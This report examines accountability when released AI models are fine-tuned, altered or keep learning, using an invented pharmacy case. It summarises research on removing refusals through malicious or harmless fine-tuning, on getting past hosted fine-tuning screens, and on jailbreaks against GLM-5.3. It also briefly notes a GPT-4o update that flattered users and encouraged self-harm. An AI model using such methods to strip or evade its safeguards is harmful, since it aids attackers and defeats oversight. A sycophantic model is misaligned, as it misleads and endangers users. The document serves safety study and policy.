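# Accountability for AI models that change after release

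## How released models change, and who takes part

Developers test AI models before release, but people often use versions that have changed since then. Companies adapt released models to their own trade, hobbyists post altered copies, and some products keep learning from their customers. Any of these changes can produce behaviour that the original developer never saw in testing and the company running the product never asked for. This raises the question of who is responsible if that behaviour hurts someone.

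Few cases of harm from modified models are well documented so far. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, called verifiable examples of concrete harm "surprisingly scarce" and suggested that one reason may be how hard it is to prove that a particular modification caused a particular harm. The small number of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that modified models are safe.

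### Weights, and how people change them

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which a fairly short program uses to turn input text into output text. Training sets these weights. In the first and usually most expensive stage, the developer has the model predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and, through safety training, to refuse some of them, such as a request for help with a weapon. Safety training changes the same weights that the model's other abilities depend on, rather than adding a separate safeguard, so later training can disrupt its effects.

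Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a much smaller set of data. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that it typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. OpenAI's guide for customers, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with fifty. Most people who fine-tune want a better tool for a narrow job, but even harmless training data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

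One popular method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. Model weights sit in large grids of numbers. Call one such grid $W_0$, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. Ordinary ("full") fine-tuning may change every number in it. LoRA instead trains two thin grids, $B$ with $m$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $n$ columns, where $r$ is far smaller than $m$ or $n$. The model then runs on

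$$W = W_0 + \tilde{\alpha}BA,$$

where $\tilde{\alpha}$ is a scaling factor. As *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains, $B$ normally starts at zero, so the add-on has no effect at first and the model begins as an exact copy of the original.

Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* puts LoRA at about 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning. LoRA greatly reduces the memory needed for training and the size of the result. According to the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course*, the add-on is a file of tens of megabytes, which a user can swap for another without reloading the base model.

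Sources disagree somewhat on whether LoRA, which trains a small add-on, changes a model as much as full fine-tuning does. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* reports that LoRA often falls short of full fine-tuning, and repeats an earlier finding that it tends to "learn less but forget less". Hugging Face's guide, drawing on research at Thinking Machines Lab, says that LoRA can match full fine-tuning with the right settings. The result probably depends largely on the amount of data. The Virginia course repeats a rule of thumb that LoRA works well as long as the add-on has at least as many trainable numbers as there are tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data's answers. Many small commercial adaptations would meet that condition, so a small file can make a substantially different product.

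### Downloaded weights and hosted fine-tuning

There are two main routes to a modified model, and they leave the original developer in very different positions.

With a hosted service, the customer uploads examples and the developer trains a private version of the model on its own machines. The customer can use the result but never receives the weights, so the developer can monitor the process. OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 safety categories and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft, whose Azure cloud offers a similar service, also screens the training data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. These checks can fail. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own interface to fine-tune GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, and got past both the data inspection and the classifiers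 that screened inputs and outputs.

Customers can easily undo a change on this route, because OpenAI saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at one moment, after each pass through the training data and lets them use the last three. OpenAI is now ending self-serve fine-tuning. In May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and from January 6, 2027 its remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running only until OpenAI retires the base model, which it will do on January 14, 2027 for versions of GPT-4.1.

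An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A developer that releases one permanently gives up nearly all of these controls. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases one-directional because a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot undo the release. The developer no longer sees who uses the model or for what, and if it publishes a corrected version, the correction reaches only those who choose to install it. In the *gpt oss model card* for its own open-weight models, OpenAI acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune away the models' refusals and that it could then neither add protections nor revoke access. OpenAI also warns that some businesses will have to build extra safeguards themselves, because the download does not include the protections around its hosted products.

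A modifier who holds the weights can examine the altered model more closely than a customer working through an interface. Williams and colleagues think such a modifier may be better placed to find and fix the risks of a change. Opening the weights shifts both knowledge and control to downstream modifiers, who may or may not use them.

There are stages between the two routes. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners, then offered wider access through an interface, and published the weights last. The open route matters more than it used to. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a UK government finding that the best open models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities. If other companies follow OpenAI in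 withdrawing self-serve fine-tuning, more people will modify strong models through open weights, where developers can see the least of what is changed.

### Systems that keep learning

On either route, somebody decides to change the model, gathers data and starts a training run that produces a new one. Some systems change without anyone deciding to change them. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues sort AI systems into four levels by where the change is stored.

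A frozen system keeps nothing between queries. Its answers may vary because it chooses words partly at random, but the odds of any given answer to a question are the same for every user on every day. With in-context learning, the system's responses depend on what has already happened in the current session, as in any long conversation with a chatbot, and the effect disappears when the session ends. Storage-based learning adds a store outside the model, such as a chatbot's memory of its user or notes that an AI agent writes for later. This store lasts from one session to the next, while the model's weights don't change. At the parameter-based level, the system's own parameters, usually its weights, change in response to use. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe this last level mostly as a subject of research, but some products already work this way, including the coding tool Cursor, whose makers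 have frequently retrained its models on live use.

They also express the idea formally. Let $z_{s,t}$ be the internal state of the system after turn $t$ of session $s$, including its memories, its weights and the conversation so far. The answer to a question $x$ is a draw from the distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. In a frozen system, $z$ keeps its starting value, so tests on the released version describe the version that people use. Those tests describe only the starting point of the other systems, because their $z$ changes with experience. Storage-based and parameter-based learning can also run separately for each user, so two customers of the same product may be using systems that behave differently.

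The levels differ in how hard a change is to reverse. A user can end a session or wipe a memory, but reversing a change to the weights requires an earlier checkpoint that somebody has kept.

Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count one-off fine-tuning by a user or ordinary new versions from the developer as continual learning, because neither involves continuous, automatic adaptation. This exclusion makes sense for their purpose, which is to work out how to test a system that keeps changing. One-off and continuous changes both matter for accountability, but a one-off change has an author and a date, while drift may have neither.

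### Who does what

Williams and colleagues list seven kinds of participant, from suppliers of computing power to users of the finished product. Five of them, slightly regrouped, matter most once a model starts to change.

| Party | What it controls | What it knows | What it often cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream developer, which trains and releases the original model | Training data, safety training, form of release | How it built and tested the base model | What others do with downloaded weights |
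| Hosting platform, which distributes models or runs them for others | What it lists and on what terms | Public descriptions of models; activity on its own machines | Use of copies that leave the platform |
| Downstream modifier, which changes another organisation's model | Data and method of the change; tests of the result | Its own change and the intended use | How the upstream developer made the base model |
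| Deployer, which puts the model to use with staff, customers or the public | Setting, instructions, filters, human checks | Its users, their complaints, what went wrong | What changed inside the model, and when |
| User | The question asked and whether to act on the answer | The case at hand | Almost everything about the model's history |

One company can fill several of these roles, and sources use different labels for them. Williams and colleagues call anyone who modifies a model a "downstream developer" and include people who only build software around it. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines a "provider" as whoever develops a system and puts it on the market under their own name, and a "deployer" as whoever uses one under their own authority. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, applies these terms in a way that helps with hard cases. It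 counts an employer or public body that runs a system on other people as the deployer, and separately identifies whoever supplied the component that failed.

Most of the trouble starts in the last column of the table. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon", from earlier work by Cobbe and colleagues, to describe how each company sees little of the chain beyond the firms it has contracts with. Some of this ignorance is deliberate. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) attributes part of it to commercial confidentiality, and adds that a supplier may not know it has created a risk. For example, a modifier that weakens a safeguard by accident may not know to warn its customers.

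### An invented pharmacy assistant

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text and releases the weights openly. A software firm downloads the model and fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of dosage references, guidance on drug interactions, and questions from pharmacy staff paired with good answers. A pharmacy chain buys the fine-tuned model and gives it to its pharmacists as an assistant at the counter. When the assistant gets something wrong, the pharmacist types in a correction. Every week, the software firm trains the model on the new corrections and replaces the version in the shops.

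The developer is upstream, the firm is the downstream modifier, the chain is the deployer and the pharmacists are the users. The customers who take the medicine have none of these roles, though they bear most of the risk. The first fine-tuning is the one-off kind that Pacchiardi and colleagues set aside. The weekly updates are parameter-based learning if they run automatically, but look more like ordinary new versions if someone at the firm reviews each one before release.

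Suppose that one week the assistant starts explaining how to get around the limits on buying a restricted medicine, a request it used to refuse. The developer can show that its original model refused. The firm can show that its pharmacy data contained nothing harmful, the chain can show that its pharmacists only corrected mistakes, and all three may be telling the truth.

### Three senses of "accountable"

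Asking which of them is accountable runs together three different questions.

One question is who had a duty to test the new version before it reached the shops, or to keep the old one ready. A second is who must explain what happened. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, reserves the word "accountability" for this second question, defining it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum, which might be a regulator, a court or a customer with a contract, can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, also base their account on answerability, and note that policymakers can use accountability before the event as well as after. The third question is who compensates the person who was hurt.

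The answers can point to different parties, so a rule that settles one question can leave the other two unresolved. In the invented case, the software firm is best placed to test each weekly version. Explaining what happened requires the firm's training records, the chain's logs from the counter and perhaps the developer's knowledge of the base model. If the firm is small, perhaps only the chain or the developer can afford to compensate a seriously injured customer.

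Computing has had this problem for a long time. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified in the software industry: the "many hands" behind any outcome, the habit of treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. Each has an obvious counterpart in the pharmacy case. The fourth is already visible in the market. Williams and colleagues point out that upstream developers publish disclaimers of liability for what others do to their models. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for such a developer, say it is "not yet settled" who bears responsibility when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. Responsibility is even harder to assign in the pharmacy case, because nobody involved meant any harm.

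## Testing before release what others could turn a model into

The developer in the invented pharmacy case can show that its original model refused the dangerous request. Developers of open-weight models usually offer this kind of evidence, but it is a poor guide to how a model will behave after other people change it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, called this the key flaw in earlier releases, whose developers had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

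A developer that wants better evidence of what others could turn its model into has to alter the model before they can. It must decide which changes to expect, make those changes and test the results, choose protections that will still work after others change the model, decide whether to release it, and tell people who modify it what they need to know.

### Which changes to expect

People modifying a model for ordinary purposes may fine-tune it, compress it to run on cheaper machines, merge it with another model or connect it to a search engine. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues explain in their survey *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) that changes like these can accidentally make a model less safe.

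People who modify a model to do harm may want it to stop refusing requests, or to become better at something dangerous. Wallace and colleagues point out that modifying a model for harmless purposes can also give it dangerous skills, because much of what makes a model good at biology or computer security is useful for attack as well as defence.

The developer also has to decide how capable an attacker to assume. Wallace and colleagues assumed one with technical expertise, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. That limit makes sense, since anyone who could build such a model would gain little from downloading one. The results hold only for attackers no stronger than the one assumed.

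In the invented case, the developer of the 70-billion-weight model might prepare four test versions: one trained on harmless trade documents, one compressed, one connected to a drug database, and one made as dangerous as its own staff can make it. Testing the most dangerous version doesn't replace testing the others. If even a determined attacker can't turn the model into a serious help with biological weapons, a careless pharmacy firm won't do so either. But the base model probably already contains information on how people get around purchase limits on medicines. Only its refusals keep it from giving that information to users, so the developer needs to test how well they hold up under ordinary use.

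### The worst-case study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ran the most thorough published test of this kind before the company released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. They took a nearly final checkpoint of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and used OpenAI's own training tools to make versions of it as dangerous as they could, a process they called malicious fine-tuning. They tested biology and cybersecurity, two of the three risks that OpenAI tracks under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. They left out the third, AI self-improvement, because gpt-oss was not close to a worrying level and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

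They soon had a version that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. For the rest of the study, they therefore assumed that attackers could remove the refusals, and measured how capable the model could become without them.

For biology, the researchers trained the model further on relevant material and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into deliberately flawed software to find hidden text. They then tested it on professional-level challenges that were not in its training data, and on five simulated computer networks.

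The researchers compared the biology results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. They used a version of o3 without refusals to generously estimate what someone could get out of a closed model by evading its safeguards. They compared the cybersecurity results with the ordinary o3 alone, which refused only 0.7% of those tasks.

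| Test of the altered gpt-oss | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
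| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Worse | No comparison |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both scored 0% | No comparison |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more biology tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. The altered model beat the human expert baseline on long written answers but did worse than experts at debugging protocols.

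Cybersecurity training achieved very little. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and it mostly failed for general reasons such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Repeated attempts could make up for some of these failures. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. They thought needing so many attempts might be acceptable to a well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

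OpenAI then considered two questions, which it set out in the model card. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to the "High" level of its framework in either area. In biology, a model at that level gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that attackers could not reach that level in either area. The second question was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. On most tests, OpenAI found another open model already at or near the same score, and the company released the weights.

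This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, though OpenAI was judging its own product. Wallace and colleagues also said they might have underestimated how capable others could make the model, because their training sets were small, they gave the model only basic tools, and they did not try putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

A worst-case test estimates what one model could become with the training methods of its time, but the weights stay in circulation while those methods improve. Wallace and colleagues found little room to improve gpt-oss at hacking, but in 2026 two Chinese companies made large gains in cyber ability by training existing models further. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as attributing every gain to later training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro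 Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more of the same kind of training. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks in the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, while an unrestricted version of K3.1 Pro solved 90.5%. These companies may well have spent more than the attacker whom Wallace and colleagues imagined. Still, K3 was an open-weight model, so other well-funded organisations could have attempted something similar.

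### Protections that outlast a change

Companies that host their own models commonly run filters around them. One program checks each request before it reaches the model, and another checks the answer before the user sees it. These filters are separate from the weights, so someone who runs a downloaded open-weight model on their own machine decides whether to use them. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have published companion safety models, which a pharmacy chain might install but a malicious user would leave out.

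A model's refusals are stored in its weights, so they are still there after someone downloads it, but they can be weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, and say that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own protected models. The gpt-oss study confirmed that further training can also remove refusals altogether.

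A lasting protection therefore has to affect what the model knows, or how its weights respond to more training.

#### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A model that was never trained on text about a dangerous subject has no hidden knowledge of it to bring out, so anyone modifying the model would have to find the material and teach it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in their 2025 *Deep Ignorance* experiments by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, and that the safeguard withstood thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. The filtering also removed many harmless documents. Several people, including Casper and O'Brien, worked on both papers, so Casper and colleagues are partly summarizing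 their own results.

OpenAI tried a milder measure with gpt-oss, and it had less effect. The company filtered hazardous material out of the model's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose training data OpenAI had not reduced this way, and found that the two did about equally well in biology. Halving the data may be too weak a measure, because a model that misses a fact in one document can often learn it from another.

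Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It does little to change a model's general tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests, and it has failed on some very narrow topics. They leave open whether it could work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need mostly the same skills.

Moonshot supplied some evidence on that question in October 2026. While training K3.1 Pro, it noticed the model's ability to exploit software flaws rising steadily. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to release. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in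 new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) adds that the company kept the model's general coding skills.

The released model solved 81% of the test tasks within three attempts, against 90.5% for the version trained without filtering. Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. A model can probably learn much of what an attacker needs from general coding practice.

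Moonshot's filter also came later in training than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. K3.1 Pro starts from K3, so it may keep whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. The two scores also compare the models as Moonshot trained them, so they don't measure how many of the lost 9.5 points a modifier could recover with further training.

Filtering may not stop a model from using information it is given after training. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained on data filtered to remove information about biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper. Connecting a filtered model to a search engine, as an ordinary product might, could have the same effect. Casper and colleagues suggest that a filtered model might still be worse at finding the information, since human experts are better than novices at searching in their own field, but they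 knew of no test of this in large models.

#### Training a model to resist tampering

The other approach starts with a model that already has dangerous knowledge. The developer trains it so that the harmful behaviour is harder to restore through later training. One method is to simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights until those attacks are less effective.

According to Casper and colleagues, the best of these defences have lasted only several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked them, and attackers have undone many leading methods within dozens of steps. Developers, by contrast, often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

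Several hundred steps is a short training run by commercial standards. If the invented pharmacy firm trains the model on its 100 million tokens in batches of 100,000, its first fine-tuning takes 1,000 steps. Those steps use harmless data, so they would probably weaken a defence less than an attack of the same length would. But a defence that lasts a few hundred steps has been tested against far less training than a modified model receives over its working life.

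Filtering looks like the stronger protection for a whole field of science, but the developer has to do it before expensive training begins and may not discover a mistake until training ends. Tamper-resistant training can come later, which makes it cheaper to try. Neither method is a guarantee, because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues. They say that even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker's main difficulty may be finding good training data, but researchers don't know how hard that is.

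#### What remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems, several of which limit what a developer can promise before release. There is no standard set of tampering tests. Results depend heavily on details such as how fast an attacker's training adjusts the weights, and a defence that stops one kind of change can fail against another. Testing every combination of attack and settings would take too many resources, and nobody yet knows which ones a developer can safely skip. Most research has studied only fine-tuning, even though people who modify models also compress and merge them.

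It is also unclear whether a model could learn a dangerous ability by combining information from documents that each look harmless. If it could, a filter that checks documents one at a time would not catch this, so the developer would need to test the finished model for that ability as well as inspect the data.

### What a hosted fine-tuning service can do

A developer that keeps the weights and fine-tunes models for its customers has more options. Before training, it can check who the customer is, scan the uploaded examples and refuse the job. After training, it can test the derived model and refuse to deploy it, as OpenAI does. Once the model is in use, the developer can keep its filters on, watch for misuse, and suspend a customer or withdraw the model.

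*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) showed in tests on OpenAI's service that determined customers can defeat this screening. Testing the finished model is therefore an important second check, but it can find only the failures that the test questions cover.

The invented pharmacy case shows how a model could pass testing despite a serious failure. Suppose the software firm had used a hosted service that blocks a model if its harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests it carries out, exceeds 5% in any category. The illegal drugs category contains 300 requests, six of which ask how to get around purchase limits. The fine-tuned model carries out all six and refuses the other 294. It passes with a rate of 2%, even though it fails every request on the subject its users are most likely to raise. A service could catch this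 by asking what the customer's product is for and adding test requests about that use.

Developers can also offer hosted fine-tuning as a trial before releasing a model's weights openly. Casper and colleagues note that a developer doing this would normally not restrict the training data, because it wants to see what people will do with the model once they have the weights.

### Deciding on release when similar models exist

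A developer that still finds some risk after this testing has to decide how much is acceptable. OpenAI decided partly by comparing its model with ones people could already download. This comparison makes sense because withholding a model protects hardly anybody if attackers can already get an equally capable one, and it denies the model to everyone with a legitimate use.

The trouble is that each release becomes part of the next developer's comparison. Take an invented rule under which a developer may release a model if its worst-case version scores no more than 3 points above the best open model on a test of dangerous ability. The best open model scores $B_0 = 40$, and experts think that serious danger begins at 60. If each developer uses the full allowance, the best score after $n$ releases is

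$$B_n = B_0 + 3n.$$

The seventh release scores 61. Every developer has kept to the rule, and each can truthfully say its own model added little. Wallace and colleagues warn of this outcome and advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well. OpenAI did so when it asked its question about the High level, which doesn't change when another developer releases a model.

The real baseline has moved quickly. In the gpt-oss study of August 2025, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rated that open model's cyber abilities level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. CAISI later found that Kimi K3 was better still. In September 2026 Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3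 could build complete attacks on its own, five months after Anthropic had announced the first model able to do so and restricted access to it. Open models now trail the closed cyber frontier by four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured for open models released between January and September 2025. A release that would have been a large step in early 2026 could look minor by the autumn.

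Moonshot tied its own decision to this moving frontier, saying that it did not want open weights to extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, it justified the release by saying that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Under a rule like this, the permitted level of danger rises whenever those closed models improve. Filtering did affect the comparison with open models, since only the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test.

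Closed models are also an awkward baseline for judging the risk of open models because their developers can change or withdraw them. In 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. It cannot do the same for copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model that Casper and colleagues say people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. An attacker who misuses a closed model may later lose access to it, so an equally capable open model still adds risk.

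Comparison with existing models makes it fair not to single out one release for blame, but it is a weak reason to call that release safe unless the developer also sets a fixed limit. The wider policy dispute over open weights includes how strict that limit should be.

Releasing a model in stages gives the developer some time to reconsider. Z.ai planned to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for only two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners can measure what a model can do, but how they use it is a poor guide to how less careful people will.

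Another possible stage is to release part of the model and keep the rest on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues warn that the two parts have to exchange data constantly, which slows the model down, and that attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part.

### What modifiers need to know

Tests done before release are most useful to modifiers who can see the results, but few developers publish much. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten widely downloaded open-weight language models released in 2025. The documentation for six mentioned selecting training data for safety, and only gpt-oss's included tests of what happens when someone tampers with the model. None mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. Some developers may have done more than they documented, but modifiers can't rely on work they don't know about.

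The software firm in the pharmacy case would need the developer's test requests as well as its scores. Suppose the base model carried out 4 of 400 harmful requests about medicines, a harmful-compliance rate of 1%. With the same 400 requests and the same marking method, the firm could check whether the rate for its own version is still 1%. The developer's results from fine-tuning the model on harmless data would also help the firm judge how much change to expect.

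The firm should also know what the developer filtered out. Text about poisons overlaps with text about drug interactions, so a filter that discards many harmless documents might leave the assistant without knowledge of a dangerous combination of medicines. If the firm knew about the filtering, it could test for that gap and fill it. But teaching the model more about toxic substances might restore some knowledge the developer meant to keep out, so the warning has to cover both dangers.

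Finally, the developer should say which of its protections do not come with the download. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists the jobs an organisation takes on when it runs that model itself, including controlling access, keeping logs, monitoring use and testing for attacks. In the pharmacy case, the software firm and the chain would have to divide these jobs, and each might assume the other was doing the monitoring.

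Publishing a detailed account of a model's weak points also helps attackers. Wallace and colleagues described their methods only in outline and kept the altered versions of gpt-oss private. A developer could similarly publish its scores and warnings but give the full set of test questions only to modifiers who identify themselves.

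## How ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety by accident

Suppose the developer in the invented pharmacy case has given the software firm all the test requests, scores and warnings it could ask for. The firm then trains the model on its own material, which contains nothing harmful. Researchers have repeatedly found that this training alone can make a model carry out requests it used to refuse. They have also found that it sometimes makes little difference or even makes the model safer.

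### The first warning, in 2023

The best-known early evidence comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. Much of their paper is about deliberate attacks, but they also fine-tuned two then-current models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat, on harmless data. They trained both on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and also trained the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of conversations about pictures. They made one pass through the data for each model.

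They then sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5, which is slightly stricter than the harmful-compliance rate because it leaves out partial help.

| Model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
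| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The Llama runs used the officially recommended settings, so careless training doesn't explain these results. Larger adjustments at each step and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Both models lost more safety on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other subjects, so an overall average can hide a serious failure in one category.

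### Mixed results on newer models

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada repeated the exercise on two newer small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). They trained each model five times on the Alpaca dataset and five times on Dolly, changing only the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training. They then tested the models on 440 unsafe requests. Compliance rose substantially for every combination of model and dataset, but the amount varied with the seed. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model carried out 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

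A year later, an overlapping team, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), reported less alarming results in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They trained four models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Besides Alpaca, they used school mathematics, science questions and reading comprehension, where they could check whether training had improved the models' answers. They then asked the models 1,840 unsafe questions. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the data and less common after that. By the fifth and last pass, both 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as when they started, and Qwen3-4B, which had started out fairly unsafe, had improved. Only the smallest model was less safe on average.

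The number of passes may therefore explain some of the disagreement. Qi and colleagues stopped after one pass in their main test, within the period when the later team saw the most damage. But Fraser and colleagues saw no recovery over five passes, so training for more passes does not reliably restore safety.

### Which harmless examples do the damage

An average over a whole dataset also hides large differences between its examples. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, found a way to rank them. They trained one copy of a model on unsafe answers and another to prefer safe ones. Comparing each copy's weights with the original's gave them a "danger direction" and a "safety direction". They then worked out how a single training step on each harmless example would move the weights, and scored the example by

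$$\text{risk}(z) = \sum_m \left( u_m(z)\cdot v_m^{\text{danger}} - u_m(z)\cdot v_m^{\text{safety}} \right).$$

Here $u_m(z)$ is the direction in which example $z$ pushes one grid of weights, $m$, and the two $v_m$ are the danger and safety directions for that grid. A high score means the example pushes the model more towards danger than towards safety.

The researchers took five groups of 1,000 examples from the Dolly dataset, ranging from the riskiest to the least risky, and trained a separate copy of each model on each group. The table shows how many harmful test requests each copy answered unsafely.

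| Group of Dolly examples | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest | 71% | 80% | 45% |
| Second | 29% | 57% | 15% |
| Third | 10% | 37% | 5% |
| Fourth | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| Least risky | 3% | 5% | under 1% |

The team chose training settings that would cause strong damage, so these figures are better evidence for the ranking than for how much safety an ordinary project would lose. Still, a firm could get very different models from two samples of the same harmless collection. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work that found the most harmful effects in examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats. A pharmacy firm's dosage tables and calculations have much the same format.

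Another experiment suggests one reason some harmless data is risky. Models sometimes refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, and training a model to answer them may teach it to refuse less in general. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, tested this by rewriting Alpaca's instructions to make a model more likely to refuse them, while keeping the original harmless answers. They discarded any pair that a content filter flagged as harmful.

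Fine-tuning on the ordinary Alpaca data left all three models almost unchanged, with average harmfulness scores between 1.00 and 1.13 on a scale from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning on the rewritten version of that data raised the scores to between 2.08 and 2.82, and fine-tuning on openly harmful answers raised them to about 4.6 or 4.7.

The researchers also inserted alarming keywords into harmless instructions. When they put four keywords at the end of each instruction, the model refused 94% of the instructions before it was trained on them, and after training it answered only 5% of harmful test requests. When they scattered the same keywords through the text, the model refused 91% of the instructions before training and answered 69% of the harmful requests after it. This is probably because a model can learn to ignore odd words that always appear in the same place, but when the words could be anywhere,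 it is easier to learn to stop refusing. Each figure comes from a single training run, though the gap between 5% and 69% is unlikely to be chance.

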